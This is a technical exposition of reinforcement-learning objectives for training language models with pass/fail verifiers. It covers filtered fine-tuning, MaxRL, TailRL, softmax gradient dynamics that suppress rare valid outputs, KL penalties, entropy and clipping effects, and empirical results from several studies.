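Filtered fine-tuning predates language models. In 1997, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton connected reinforcement learning with expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. Here, the observed event is the verifier's acceptance, and the hidden variable is the accepted output. One round of EM finds the distribution of outputs given acceptance and refits the model to it.

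A short calculation shows why this works. Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one, with pass rates $p$ and $p'$. Then

$$p' = p\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)} \,\Big|\, \text{accepted}\right],$$

and because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

$$\log p' \ge \log p + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi'(y) - \log \pi(y) \mid \text{accepted}\right].$$

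If the refit raises the average log-probability of accepted outputs, the pass rate must rise too. This guarantee doesn't require small steps, unlike the usual ones for gradient methods. In a related result, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proved that imitating successes exactly solves a problem of maximising improvement within a limited distance from the old policy, and that it can't make the policy worse.

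Later methods differ mainly in where the good examples come from. Thomas Anthony and colleagues introduced expert iteration in 2017 for the board game Hex. A tree search finds better moves than the network would choose unaided, and the network learns to imitate them. STaR, from 2022, applied the filtering idea to language models. The model writes reasoning for a set of questions, and the developers fine-tune it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model fails a question, they give it the correct answer and have it write reasoning that leads there, which can produce training examples that ordinary sampling missed. ReST-EM, from 2023, made the EM connection explicit and alternated between sampling a large batch of solutions and fine-tuning on the correct ones.

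The first gradient step on a fresh batch of accepted outputs is a policy-gradient step, but its objective depends on how the developer combines outputs across prompts. If the developer first averages over each prompt's accepted outputs, the objective is close to $\log p$. If the developer instead pools all accepted outputs, a prompt with twelve successes counts twelve times as much as one with a single success. Each prompt's average contribution is then proportional to $\nabla_\theta p$, so its weight is 1, as in REINFORCE.

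From the second step on, the match is no longer exact, because the model has changed but the examples still come from the old one. Further steps are ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset. Suppose a model can write ten proofs of a theorem, each with a probability of 1%, and a batch contains just one of them. If the model is flexible enough to fit that proof perfectly, training on it brings the pass rate to 100%, but the probability of the other nine falls to zero. The EM inequality doesn't prevent this. With a finite batch, it doesn't even guarantee a higher pass rate, because training may lower the probability of the unsampled successes by more than it raises the probability of the sampled ones.

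Repeated exact conditioning can't add actions that the initial policy could never take. According to *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026), it converges, in a broad class of decision problems, to a policy that is optimal among the actions the initial policy could take.

### Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning

Sampling until something passes would require about a million attempts for the once-in-a-million proof, so developers normally fix the number of rollouts. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a fixed number can achieve. Their method, MaxRL, starts from the power series for the logarithm:

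$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, or one minus pass@k. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k.$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The later ones reward the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts, and they matter most when $p$ is small. Stopping after $T$ terms produces a compromise between the pass rate and its logarithm. Since $\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla_\theta p$, the weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is a geometric series:

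$$w_T(p) = 1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots + (1-p)^{T-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}.$$

This equals 1 for $T = 1$ and approaches $1/p$ as $T$ grows, but it never exceeds $T$.

The basic estimator is very simple. Out of $N$ rollouts, let $K$ be the number that pass. REINFORCE adds up the score functions of the accepted rollouts and divides by $N$, whereas MaxRL divides by $K$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\, s_i \quad \text{if } K \ge 1, \qquad \hat g = 0 \quad \text{if } K = 0.$$

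If at least one rollout passes, the accepted rollouts are independent samples from the accepted outputs, so the average of their score functions has expected value $\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta p/p$. At least one rollout passes with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and otherwise the update is zero. The estimator's expected value is therefore $1-(1-p)^N$ times $\nabla_\theta p/p$, which equals $w_N(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$, the series stopped after $N$ terms.

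Davis and Recht had already analysed this estimator as a form of filtered fine-tuning, and their formula for its objective is the same truncated series up to a constant. Tajwar and colleagues added experiments, a way to reduce noise, and an interpretation in terms of pass@k. More rollouts make the estimate less noisy in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to $\log p$.

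In practice, MaxRL subtracts the average score function of the whole group and skips the prompt if no rollout passed. This gives each rollout an advantage of $(R_i - \bar R)/\bar R$ and lowers the order of the series from $N$ to $N-1$. For one success in eight rollouts, the accepted rollout gets an advantage of +7 and each rejected one gets −1. GRPO gives 2.6 and −0.38, and REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline gives 0.875 and −0.125.

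With realistic group sizes, the weights on very hard problems are far below the ideal values. The table below uses the MaxRL estimator without the baseline. The GRPO values come from Davis and Recht's formula, without the small constant that implementations add to the denominator.

| Method | Rollouts | Weight at $p = 0.01$ | Weight at $p = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | any number | 1 | 1 |
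| GRPO | 16 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| GRPO | 128 | 8.3 | 11 |
| MaxRL | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| MaxRL | 128 | 72 | 127 |

When the pass rate $p$ is far below $1/N$, a group of $N$ samples almost never contains two successes. On such a prompt, the basic MaxRL estimator is nearly the same as REINFORCE with a step $N$ times as large. Each success produces a larger update, but successes are no more frequent at a given pass rate.

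### What the experiments found

Tajwar and colleagues first trained an image classifier from scratch on ImageNet, where they could compute $\log p$ exactly. The model sampled one of 1,000 labels and received a reward of 1 if the label was right, so the initial pass rate was about 0.1%. With 1,024 or more rollouts per image, MaxRL came close to exact maximum-likelihood training, while REINFORCE hardly learned.

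This experiment confirms that the estimator behaves as the theory predicts, but it's weak evidence for weighting hard examples more than easy ones. At the start, every image has roughly the same pass rate, so the weight $1/p$ mostly multiplies the whole step by about 1,000. Tajwar and colleagues tried learning rates only up to ten times their usual one, so REINFORCE may have failed partly because its steps were too small.

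The maze experiments are more informative. A transformer with 3 million parameters was trained on a million different mazes to find paths through $17 \times 17$ grids. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) at 128 rollouts, and MaxRL with 16 rollouts beat GRPO with 128.

In another test, SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, trained for 50 epochs on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. The table gives results, in percent, from this test and a longer maze run, both with 128 rollouts per problem. An entropy bonus is an extra reward for randomness.

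| Method | Maze pass@1 | Maze pass@256 | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| Direct training on pass@16 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO reached their peak single-attempt accuracy after about 10 epochs. MaxRL overtook them at around 30, but only by a small margin. Its advantage at 1,024 attempts was much larger. GRPO and RLOO had pushed most training problems to a pass rate near 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept many at intermediate pass rates.

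On GSM8K, MaxRL also reached a higher pass@16 than training directly on pass@16 did (60.3% versus 53.6%). This fits Davis and Recht's observation that the objectives share the same ideal solution, since the differences must then come from how training proceeds and what the model can learn along the way.

In their largest experiments, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. They compared MaxRL with GRPO on four benchmarks, including the 2025 AIME. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

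The paper's headline claim of a 20-fold gain comes from these models and refers to how many fewer answers one must sample after training to match the GRPO model's pass@k. MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples on the four main benchmarks, and the largest ratio on four additional benchmarks was 20.5. This reduction requires a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer. It doesn't mean that training was 20 times faster or that the model solved 20 times as many problems.

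Tajwar and colleagues also drew 4,096 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The base model and the GRPO model each solved 23 at least once, and the MaxRL model solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved. On those three, only 15 of its 12,288 attempts were correct. As further evidence of new capabilities, they report that the base model assigned these 15 answers a much lower probability per token than its own incorrect answers. But this comparison is weak evidence, because a model usually assigns a higher probability to its own samples than to another model's.

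### How much emphasis hard problems need

Other researchers have found more mixed results. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares MaxRL with REINFORCE in training that combines reinforcement learning with midtraining, a stage of further training on text. With midtraining at a constant 2% share, REINFORCE finished with higher single-attempt accuracy in mathematics, 24.81% against 23.99%. MaxRL had higher pass@32 in mathematics in all six mixtures tested.

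*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) used MaxRL's advantage to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write formally verified programs. In early runs, Yang saw no large or consistent difference from GRPO's normalisation, though the comparison was not controlled.

The best weighting may also be much milder than $1/p$. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming and software engineering. They multiplied the usual advantage by $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$. When $\alpha > 1$, this factor reduces the influence of easy problems but never exceeds 1. The total push on successful rollouts is then proportional to $p(1-p)^\alpha$, which peaks at $p = 1/(1+\alpha)$. Pass@100 was highest when the peak lay at pass rates between 25% and 40%.

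With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the peak is at 33%, and a problem with a pass rate of 1% gets about twice the weight of one at 50%. Under $\log p$, it would get 50 times the weight. A moderate shift away from easy problems may therefore be enough to keep a model improving over many attempts. Decugis and colleagues also found that a schedule that adjusts the weights during training beat the best fixed weighting at every number of attempts they measured.

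Together, these studies give good evidence that the choice of $h$ affects how much a trained model benefits from repeated sampling. The evidence that $\log p$ improves single-attempt accuracy is weaker, and most of it comes from MaxRL's developers.

### Rewards between zero and one

Some tasks have degrees of success. A program can be correct but slow, and a path through a maze can reach the goal by a detour. If only the best possible result counts as a success, the model might never achieve it. A lower threshold would give the model more successes to learn from, but would not reward improvement beyond the threshold.

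Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a threshold by using all of them. For a reward between 0 and 1, let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that a rollout's reward exceeds $\tau$. The ordinary expected reward is the area under this curve, $\int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau$. Their method, TailRL, instead maximises

$$\int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

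TailRL weights each reward level $\tau$ by $1/p(\tau)$, so levels the model rarely reaches count for more. For a 0/1 reward, every threshold describes the same event, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL. In TailRL, best-of-k terms replace the pass@k terms in MaxRL's series, where best-of-k is the expected highest reward among $k$ rollouts.

To estimate the gradient, TailRL divides the credit for each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed it. Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Three of them exceed the thresholds below 0.5, so each gets a third of 0.5, or about 0.17. Only the best rollout exceeds the thresholds from 0.5 to 1, so it also gets the remaining 0.5, for a total of about 0.67. That is four times the weight of a rollout with reward 0.5, compared with twice under plain REINFORCE. TailRL can therefore give different weights to accepted solutions to the same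 problem, but only if the better ones earn higher rewards, which a pass/fail reward doesn't allow.

In the clearest experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the speedup for a correct one, so copying the input reliably gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input. Over 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward stayed just below 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. On held-out problems, the best of its 1,024 attempts per problem was on average 7.7 times as fast as the input, while the other two models produced no speedup.

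GRPO and RLOO thus did worse even on average reward, which RLOO directly maximises, so copying is a poor solution by that measure too. Both methods seem to have converged on copying because it was common and safe early in training, and then to have stopped producing the faster programs that could have moved them away from it.

In a maze task, Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied how often the initial model found a shortest path, from about 1% down to 0.01%. With 16 rollouts per maze, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the weakest initial models, whereas TailRL succeeded. The three methods performed similarly when the initial model was better. At a success rate of 0.01%, about 99.8% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain no shortest path at the start. TailRL could still learn from these groups because the reward gave partial credit for getting closer to the goal.

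Partial credit helps only if it leads toward real solutions. In exploratory runs, Yang gave programs extra reward for structural features such as closed code blocks and loop annotations, and final performance repeatedly got worse.

### Groups with no success

When none of the samples for a prompt pass a pass/fail verifier, the choice of $h$ makes no difference. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both zero, so GRPO's formula divides zero by zero, and implementations typically skip the prompt or add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. MaxRL also skips the prompt, and filtered fine-tuning has nothing to imitate, so these methods, like plain REINFORCE, leave the model unchanged. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the developer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the policy gradient will help.

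Maximizing $\log p$ would give the once-in-a-million proof a weight of a million. With 16 rollouts, MaxRL gives it an average weight of 16, all from the rare groups of rollouts that contain the proof.

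## What the average update does to a rare valid output

A rare valid output can stay rare even without bad luck in sampling. Suppose a developer could compute the exact policy gradient, as if each batch contained every possible output in its true proportion. The once-in-a-million proof would then receive a tiny share of the credit at every step, but its probability would still grow extremely slowly at first. If the model also had a more common way to prove the theorem, the rare proof could become even rarer.

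### One logit per output

The effect is easiest to see in a model with one prompt, a finite list of complete outputs, and a separate logit $\theta_y$ for each output $y$. The verifier in this model makes no mistakes, so it accepts exactly the valid outputs. The model has an exact solution, but it can't predict what a training run will do because real language models share parameters between outputs.

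Averaging the reward times the softmax score function gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,r(y) - \pi(y)\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - p\big).$$

If the steps are small, we can treat training as continuous and write $d\theta_y/dt = \pi(y)(r(y)-p)$. Time $t$ is the sum of the step sizes, so 100 steps of size 0.01 take one unit of time. The logits of valid outputs always rise and those of wrong outputs always fall, but each changes at a rate proportional to the output's probability.

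A rising logit doesn't guarantee a rising probability, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. An output gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average:

$$\frac{d \log \pi(y)}{dt} = \frac{d\theta_y}{dt} - \sum_z \pi(z)\,\frac{d\theta_z}{dt}.$$

If only one output is valid, its probability is the pass rate $p$, and substituting the logit changes gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2\Big[(1-p)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong } w} \pi(w)^2\Big].$$

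One factor of $p$ appears because the gradient weights each output by how often the model produces it. The other comes from the softmax, where the same change in a logit moves a small probability less than a large one.

While $p$ is small, the bracket is about 1 if many wrong outputs each have a tiny share of the probability, and about 2 if a single wrong output has nearly all of it. Because $p$ grows at a rate of order $p^2$, it takes a time of order $1/p_0$ to rise well above its starting value $p_0$. With many wrong outputs, going from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes 10,017 units of time. The first doubling takes about 5,000 of those units, and the last, from 0.25 to 0.5, takes about five.

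Splitting the output into tokens helps, but not enough. Suppose a proof has twenty choices, each with its own logit and a 50% chance of going right, and let $p$ be the probability that the whole proof is right. Each logit at first moves at a rate of $p/2$, because a good choice earns a reward only if the other nineteen are also good. Since $p$ starts at about one in a million, the proof takes more than 200,000 units to reach a probability of one half.

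### The natural gradient

The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move. The natural gradient measures it by how much the output distribution changes, which means multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. With one logit per output, the ordinary gradient is that matrix times the list of verdicts $r$. Cancelling the matrix with a generalised inverse leaves just $r$, up to a constant that the softmax ignores. The natural gradient therefore raises the logits of all valid outputs at the same rate, however rare they are:

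$$\frac{d\log\pi(y)}{dt} = r(y) - p, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p).$$

This is logistic growth, and reaching one half takes $\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$ units, or roughly $\ln(1/p_0)$. Starting from $p_0 = 0.0001$, it takes 9.2 units, compared with 10,017 for the ordinary gradient.

The weights that GRPO and filtered fine-tuning put on hard problems also shorten the time it takes to reach a pass rate of one half. The table lists this time for exact gradients, with one valid output and many wrong ones. If a single wrong output had all the remaining probability, the times in the first three rows would be half as long.

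| Update | From 0.0001 | From 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 10,017 | 1,000,027 |
| GRPO weighting, large groups | 200 | 2,000 |
| Gradient of $\log p$ | 10.2 | 14.8 |
| Natural gradient | 9.2 | 13.8 |

On a single prompt, the first three methods differ only in speed. The natural gradient follows a different path, which matters when there is more than one valid output. Calculating it exactly for a large language model also takes far too much compute. None of these short times applies to a run that estimates its gradients from a few rollouts and never samples the valid output.

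### What the convergence theorems guarantee

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the ordinary exact gradient eventually reaches the best output. With a step size of 2/5, the gap between the best possible reward and the expected reward after $t$ steps is at most $5/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best output has had so far. For a single valid output that starts at 0.0001, this guarantees a pass rate of one half only after a billion steps. The equation for $dp/dt$ gives about 25,000 steps, so the bound is far too loose to predict how long a rare output needs.

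A rare best action can take longer to become likely when rewards have intermediate values. Mei and colleagues gave three actions rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and compared two starting policies. Training converged quickly when the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, but it followed a considerably different path when those percentages were swapped. The logit equation explains the difference. After the swap, the second-best action gains probability first, and once it has most of the probability, the best action becomes less likely for a while before it can recover.

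Convergence can take far longer in problems with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a decision problem in which the policy starts out uniform, each state offers at most three actions, and the gradients are exact. The states form a chain, and the number of updates each main state needs is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the number needed by the state two places before it. If one state needed 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later would need at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The natural gradient avoids this growth, and the number of updates it needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

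The chain designed by Li and colleagues rules out any general guarantee that exact policy gradients find good behaviour in a reasonable time. They made it as hard as possible, so it doesn't show that language models train this slowly.

### Two valid outputs

Suppose a problem has two valid outputs, and the model produces $a$ with probability 0.5 and $b$ with probability 0.001. The pass rate is then 0.501, and wrong outputs make up the other 0.499. The ordinary gradient raises the logit of $a$ at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.499$, or about 0.25 per unit of time, and the logit of $b$ at about 0.0005.

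If there are many wrong outputs and each is rare, the average logit rises at about 0.125, almost entirely because of $a$. The log-probability of $b$ therefore changes at a rate of $0.0005 - 0.1248$, a fall of about 0.124 per unit of time. The log-probability of a typical wrong output falls at 0.125, so training suppresses $b$ almost as fast as it suppresses the mistakes, even though the verifier accepts $b$. By the time the pass rate reaches 99%, the probability of $b$ has dropped from 0.001 to about 0.00002.

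The result depends on how the wrong outputs share their probability. If one wrong output has all 0.499 of that probability, its logit falls about as fast as $a$'s rises, so the average hardly moves and $b$ gains about 0.0005 per unit of time.

With many rare wrong outputs, a valid output gains probability only if

$$\pi(y) > \sum_{\text{valid } v} \pi(v)^2.$$

This condition is hard to meet. If $b$ had a probability of 0.2 in the example, the right-hand side would be 0.29 and $b$'s probability would still fall relative to $a$'s. Replacing $p$ with $\log p$ would change only how fast this happens.

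Under the natural gradient, the log-probabilities of $a$ and $b$ both rise at a rate of 0.499, so $a$ stays exactly 500 times as likely as $b$. As the pass rate approaches 100%, the probability of $b$ rises to about 0.002, twice its starting value.

Both endpoints have a perfect pass rate, so their expected reward is the same. The difference between them matters if $b$ uses a method that would also work on problems where $a$ fails.

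### The optimum with a KL penalty

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model $q$, usually the model from before the training. The objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)},$$

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much $\pi$ differs from $q$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$ and require the probabilities to add up to one. This makes $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/q(y))$ the same for every output, so

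$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_z q(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}}.$$

With a pass/fail verifier, every valid output gets the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$. Valid outputs therefore keep their relative frequencies from the reference model, and the odds of success are multiplied by that factor:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

If $p_0$ is one in a million, the optimal pass rate is 2.2% for $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% for $\beta = 0.05$. The pass rate rises this sharply because the factor is exponential, about 22,000 in the first case and 485 million in the second.

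Natural-gradient training that starts from $q$ with no penalty reaches the policy proportional to $q(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$ after $t$ units of time. This is exactly the penalised optimum for $\beta = 1/t$, so ten units of training give the same policy as a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$.

The policy $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective, but training with the ordinary gradient may stop far short of it. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty's gradient is zero, and the wait for the once-in-a-million proof is still up to a million units.

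The penalty also does little to restore an output that training has already suppressed. In the two-output example, suppose the pass rate has reached 99% and the probability of $b$ has fallen to 0.00002. With $\beta = 0.1$, its probability at the optimum would be about 0.002. But the gradient on the logit of $b$ contains the factor $\pi(b)$, so the logit rises by only about 0.00001 per unit of time.

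### Rare proofs in Lean

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) looked for this neglect in formal mathematics. They trained a 2024 DeepSeek theorem-proving model with GRPO for one pass over 9,600 theorems, drawing 32 proofs of each. Lean, a proof checker, served as the verifier, so false acceptances were not a concern. For the first 800 problems, they ranked the proofs in each group by their probability under the initial model and checked which of the correct ones had become more likely by the end of training. The correct proofs that were most likely at the start had usually become more likely, but the rarest almost never had. The trained model did better than the initial one with up to 16 attempts, but worse with hundreds.

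He and colleagues found this puzzling. GRPO's objective depends on the ratio of new to old probability, and raising a rare proof's probability by 20% takes a smaller absolute increase than raising a common one's, so they suspected a bias in the optimiser. The softmax calculation suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. Suppose $a$ appears 16 times in a group of 32 and $b$ appears once. Each copy gets the same advantage, so the update raises the logit of $a$ sixteen times as much as that of $b$. Since $a$ has half the probability, the probability-weighted average logit rises about eight times as much as the logit of $b$, and $b$ loses probability even though the batch rewards it. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) makes the same point about GRPO, that a form of solution that recurs in a group receives more total credit simply because it recurs.

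Free logits can't fully explain the theorem prover's behavior, because the prover shares its parameters across 9,600 problems and training on later problems also changes its proofs of earlier ones. But He et al. reproduced the bias in a toy problem with 128 actions and a small two-layer network, so the bias doesn't require a language model.

Their main remedy, the unlikeliness reward, lowers the reward for common correct proofs. The most probable proof in a group receives about 0.75 if it is correct and the least probable receives about 1, while incorrect proofs still receive 0. They also tried taking several gradient steps on each batch. The early steps raise the probabilities of the common proofs until they reach the clipping limit and stop contributing to the gradient, so the later steps act on the rare ones.

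| Training | Theorems proved at least once during the run |
|---|---|
| No updates | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two steps per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two steps per batch | 8,065 |

The modified runs also used a KL coefficient of 0.1, where the standard run used 0.02. He et al. therefore trained another model with the stronger penalty but none of the other modifications. This model no longer fell behind the initial model at large numbers of attempts, but it wasn't much better either, and the rare proofs still didn't become more likely. If we take 0.1 as $\beta$, the theoretical optimum would instead raise a pass rate of 1 in 512 to about 98%.

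The new reward brought modest gains. It slightly lowered the model's success rate when given one or two attempts, and in a larger run the model did about as well as DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version on miniF2F, a standard test.

### Learning only from failures

If repeated successes crowd out rare ones, putting less weight on successes should help. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. One learned only from its correct answers, and another only from its incorrect ones, so successes had no weight. The third learned from both, with the weight of correct answers multiplied by 0.1. The table gives the percentage of problems each solved on the MATH test set.

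| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, correct answers at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 |

The model trained only on failures scored within a point of GRPO on single attempts and lost nothing at 256 attempts. The model trained only on correct answers lost 5.7 points at 256 attempts. Its entropy also fell quickly, while the entropy of the model trained on failures stayed close to its starting value.

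Because of the softmax, rewarding an output takes probability from every alternative, valid or not, while penalising it gives probability back to them. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0000045, and the model samples the first one in an answer that fails. To first order, a penalty of unit size raises the log-probability of the second token, which was already plausible, by about 0.39, and that of the third by only about 0.12. As Zhu and colleagues note, training on failures refines what the model already knows rather than introducing entirely new behaviour. It prevents some loss of diversity but does little to make a once-in-a-million proof common.

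This remedy also needs a model that is already good. Both models in the study were Qwen models, and the 7-billion-parameter one solved 63% of the test problems on the first attempt before reinforcement learning. If nearly all the alternatives to a wrong answer are also wrong, moving probability from it to them achieves much less.

### Entropy and reward

Many researchers track the average entropy of a model's next-token distributions as a cheap measure of diversity. With free logits, the change in entropy after a small step of size $\eta$ is

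$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\; \pi(y)\,A(y)\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives this from the same logit update as above. Entropy falls if the likely outputs are the ones that earn rewards, and it can rise if the unlikely ones do. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the covariance in training runs with PPO, GRPO and two other methods, and *ENVS* (2026) reports that it stayed positive throughout.

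Cui and colleagues also found a simple relation between performance $R$ and entropy, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each set of runs. On this view, training improves performance by lowering entropy, so it stalls at a ceiling of $b - a$ when the entropy reaches zero. A model whose entropy has fallen from 1 to 0.1 has made 94% of the gains that the formula allows.

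Later work gives good reasons not to treat the formula as a law. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, describes one run whose entropy stayed high while its accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy accompanied productive sharpening.

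*Revisiting Entropy* traces the entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which fits the results of Zhu and colleagues. *UloRL* (2025) narrows the cause to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. When *UloRL* excluded those tokens from the update, entropy rose during training instead of falling.

Raising entropy directly can make performance worse. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO gradually stops models from using words such as "wait" and "however" where they are unlikely, although these words often begin a new line of reasoning. Adding an entropy bonus made irrelevant words such as "cost" more common, and performance collapsed even sooner. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution, in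 which every word is equally likely, so it favours nonsense as much as useful alternatives. A penalty that protects only unlikely tokens above a probability cutoff worked better, raising average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 60.17%, 2.66 percentage points higher than earlier methods.

### The effect of clipping

PPO and GRPO limit how far each batch can change a token's probability. With the usual clip range of 0.2, a token in a successful answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a failed answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The upper limit doesn't affect tokens that are already likely, because a 20% rise from a probability of 0.9, for example, would take it above 1. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches the limit at about 0.012.

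In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified setting, the upper clipping limit tends to reduce entropy and the lower limit tends to increase it. The proof assumes that a single token has most of the probability, as is normal for trained language models. With the usual symmetric limits, the upper one has the stronger effect, so entropy fell even when Park and colleagues assigned rewards at random, which gave the model nothing to learn.

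They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with real rewards. Removing the upper limit raised the average pass@32 on four benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed at about 38%. Removing the lower limit reduced both. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each setting had only three runs, and results on some benchmarks differed widely between runs. The directions are more certain because *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also found that loosening the upper limit slows or reverses the fall in entropy, and that loosening the lower limit speeds up the fall.

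Clipping is only part of the cause, because entropy fell in Park and colleagues' experiments with real rewards even without the upper limit. The limit also resets with each batch, so it doesn't permanently keep a rare token's probability low. At 20% per batch, that probability could rise from one in a million to one half in 72 batches, provided every batch sampled and rewarded the token.

### Where solutions lose their diversity

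A model can lose a type of solution because it can no longer carry it out, or because it no longer starts it. Zhou and Li (2026) separated these possibilities in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could count those a model never produces. They grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation.

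In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO gave 320 answers to each of 150 new puzzles at several stages of training. Between steps 50 and 275, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the average share of a puzzle's solutions that appeared at least once fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. On the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both stages, the share fell from 56.4% to 28.6%, so the drop didn't come only from hard puzzles that the model stopped solving.

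Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by their solver and measured the probability the model gave them early and late in training. Nearly all the change was at the start of the solutions. On average, the probability of each token fell by a factor of about 90 before the first operation and only 1.3 after it. They found a similar pattern in a public model trained with GRPO.

The late model often finished a solution when given its opening. Without help, it produced a valid solution with the chosen opening in 1.8% of attempts. When given the first number and operation, it did so in 21.2%, up from 11.3% at step 50. Training had therefore made the model better at completing solutions that it was becoming less likely to begin. Another test used 28 openings that the model had used regularly at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. Given one of these openings, it still reached a valid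 solution 52.9% of the time.

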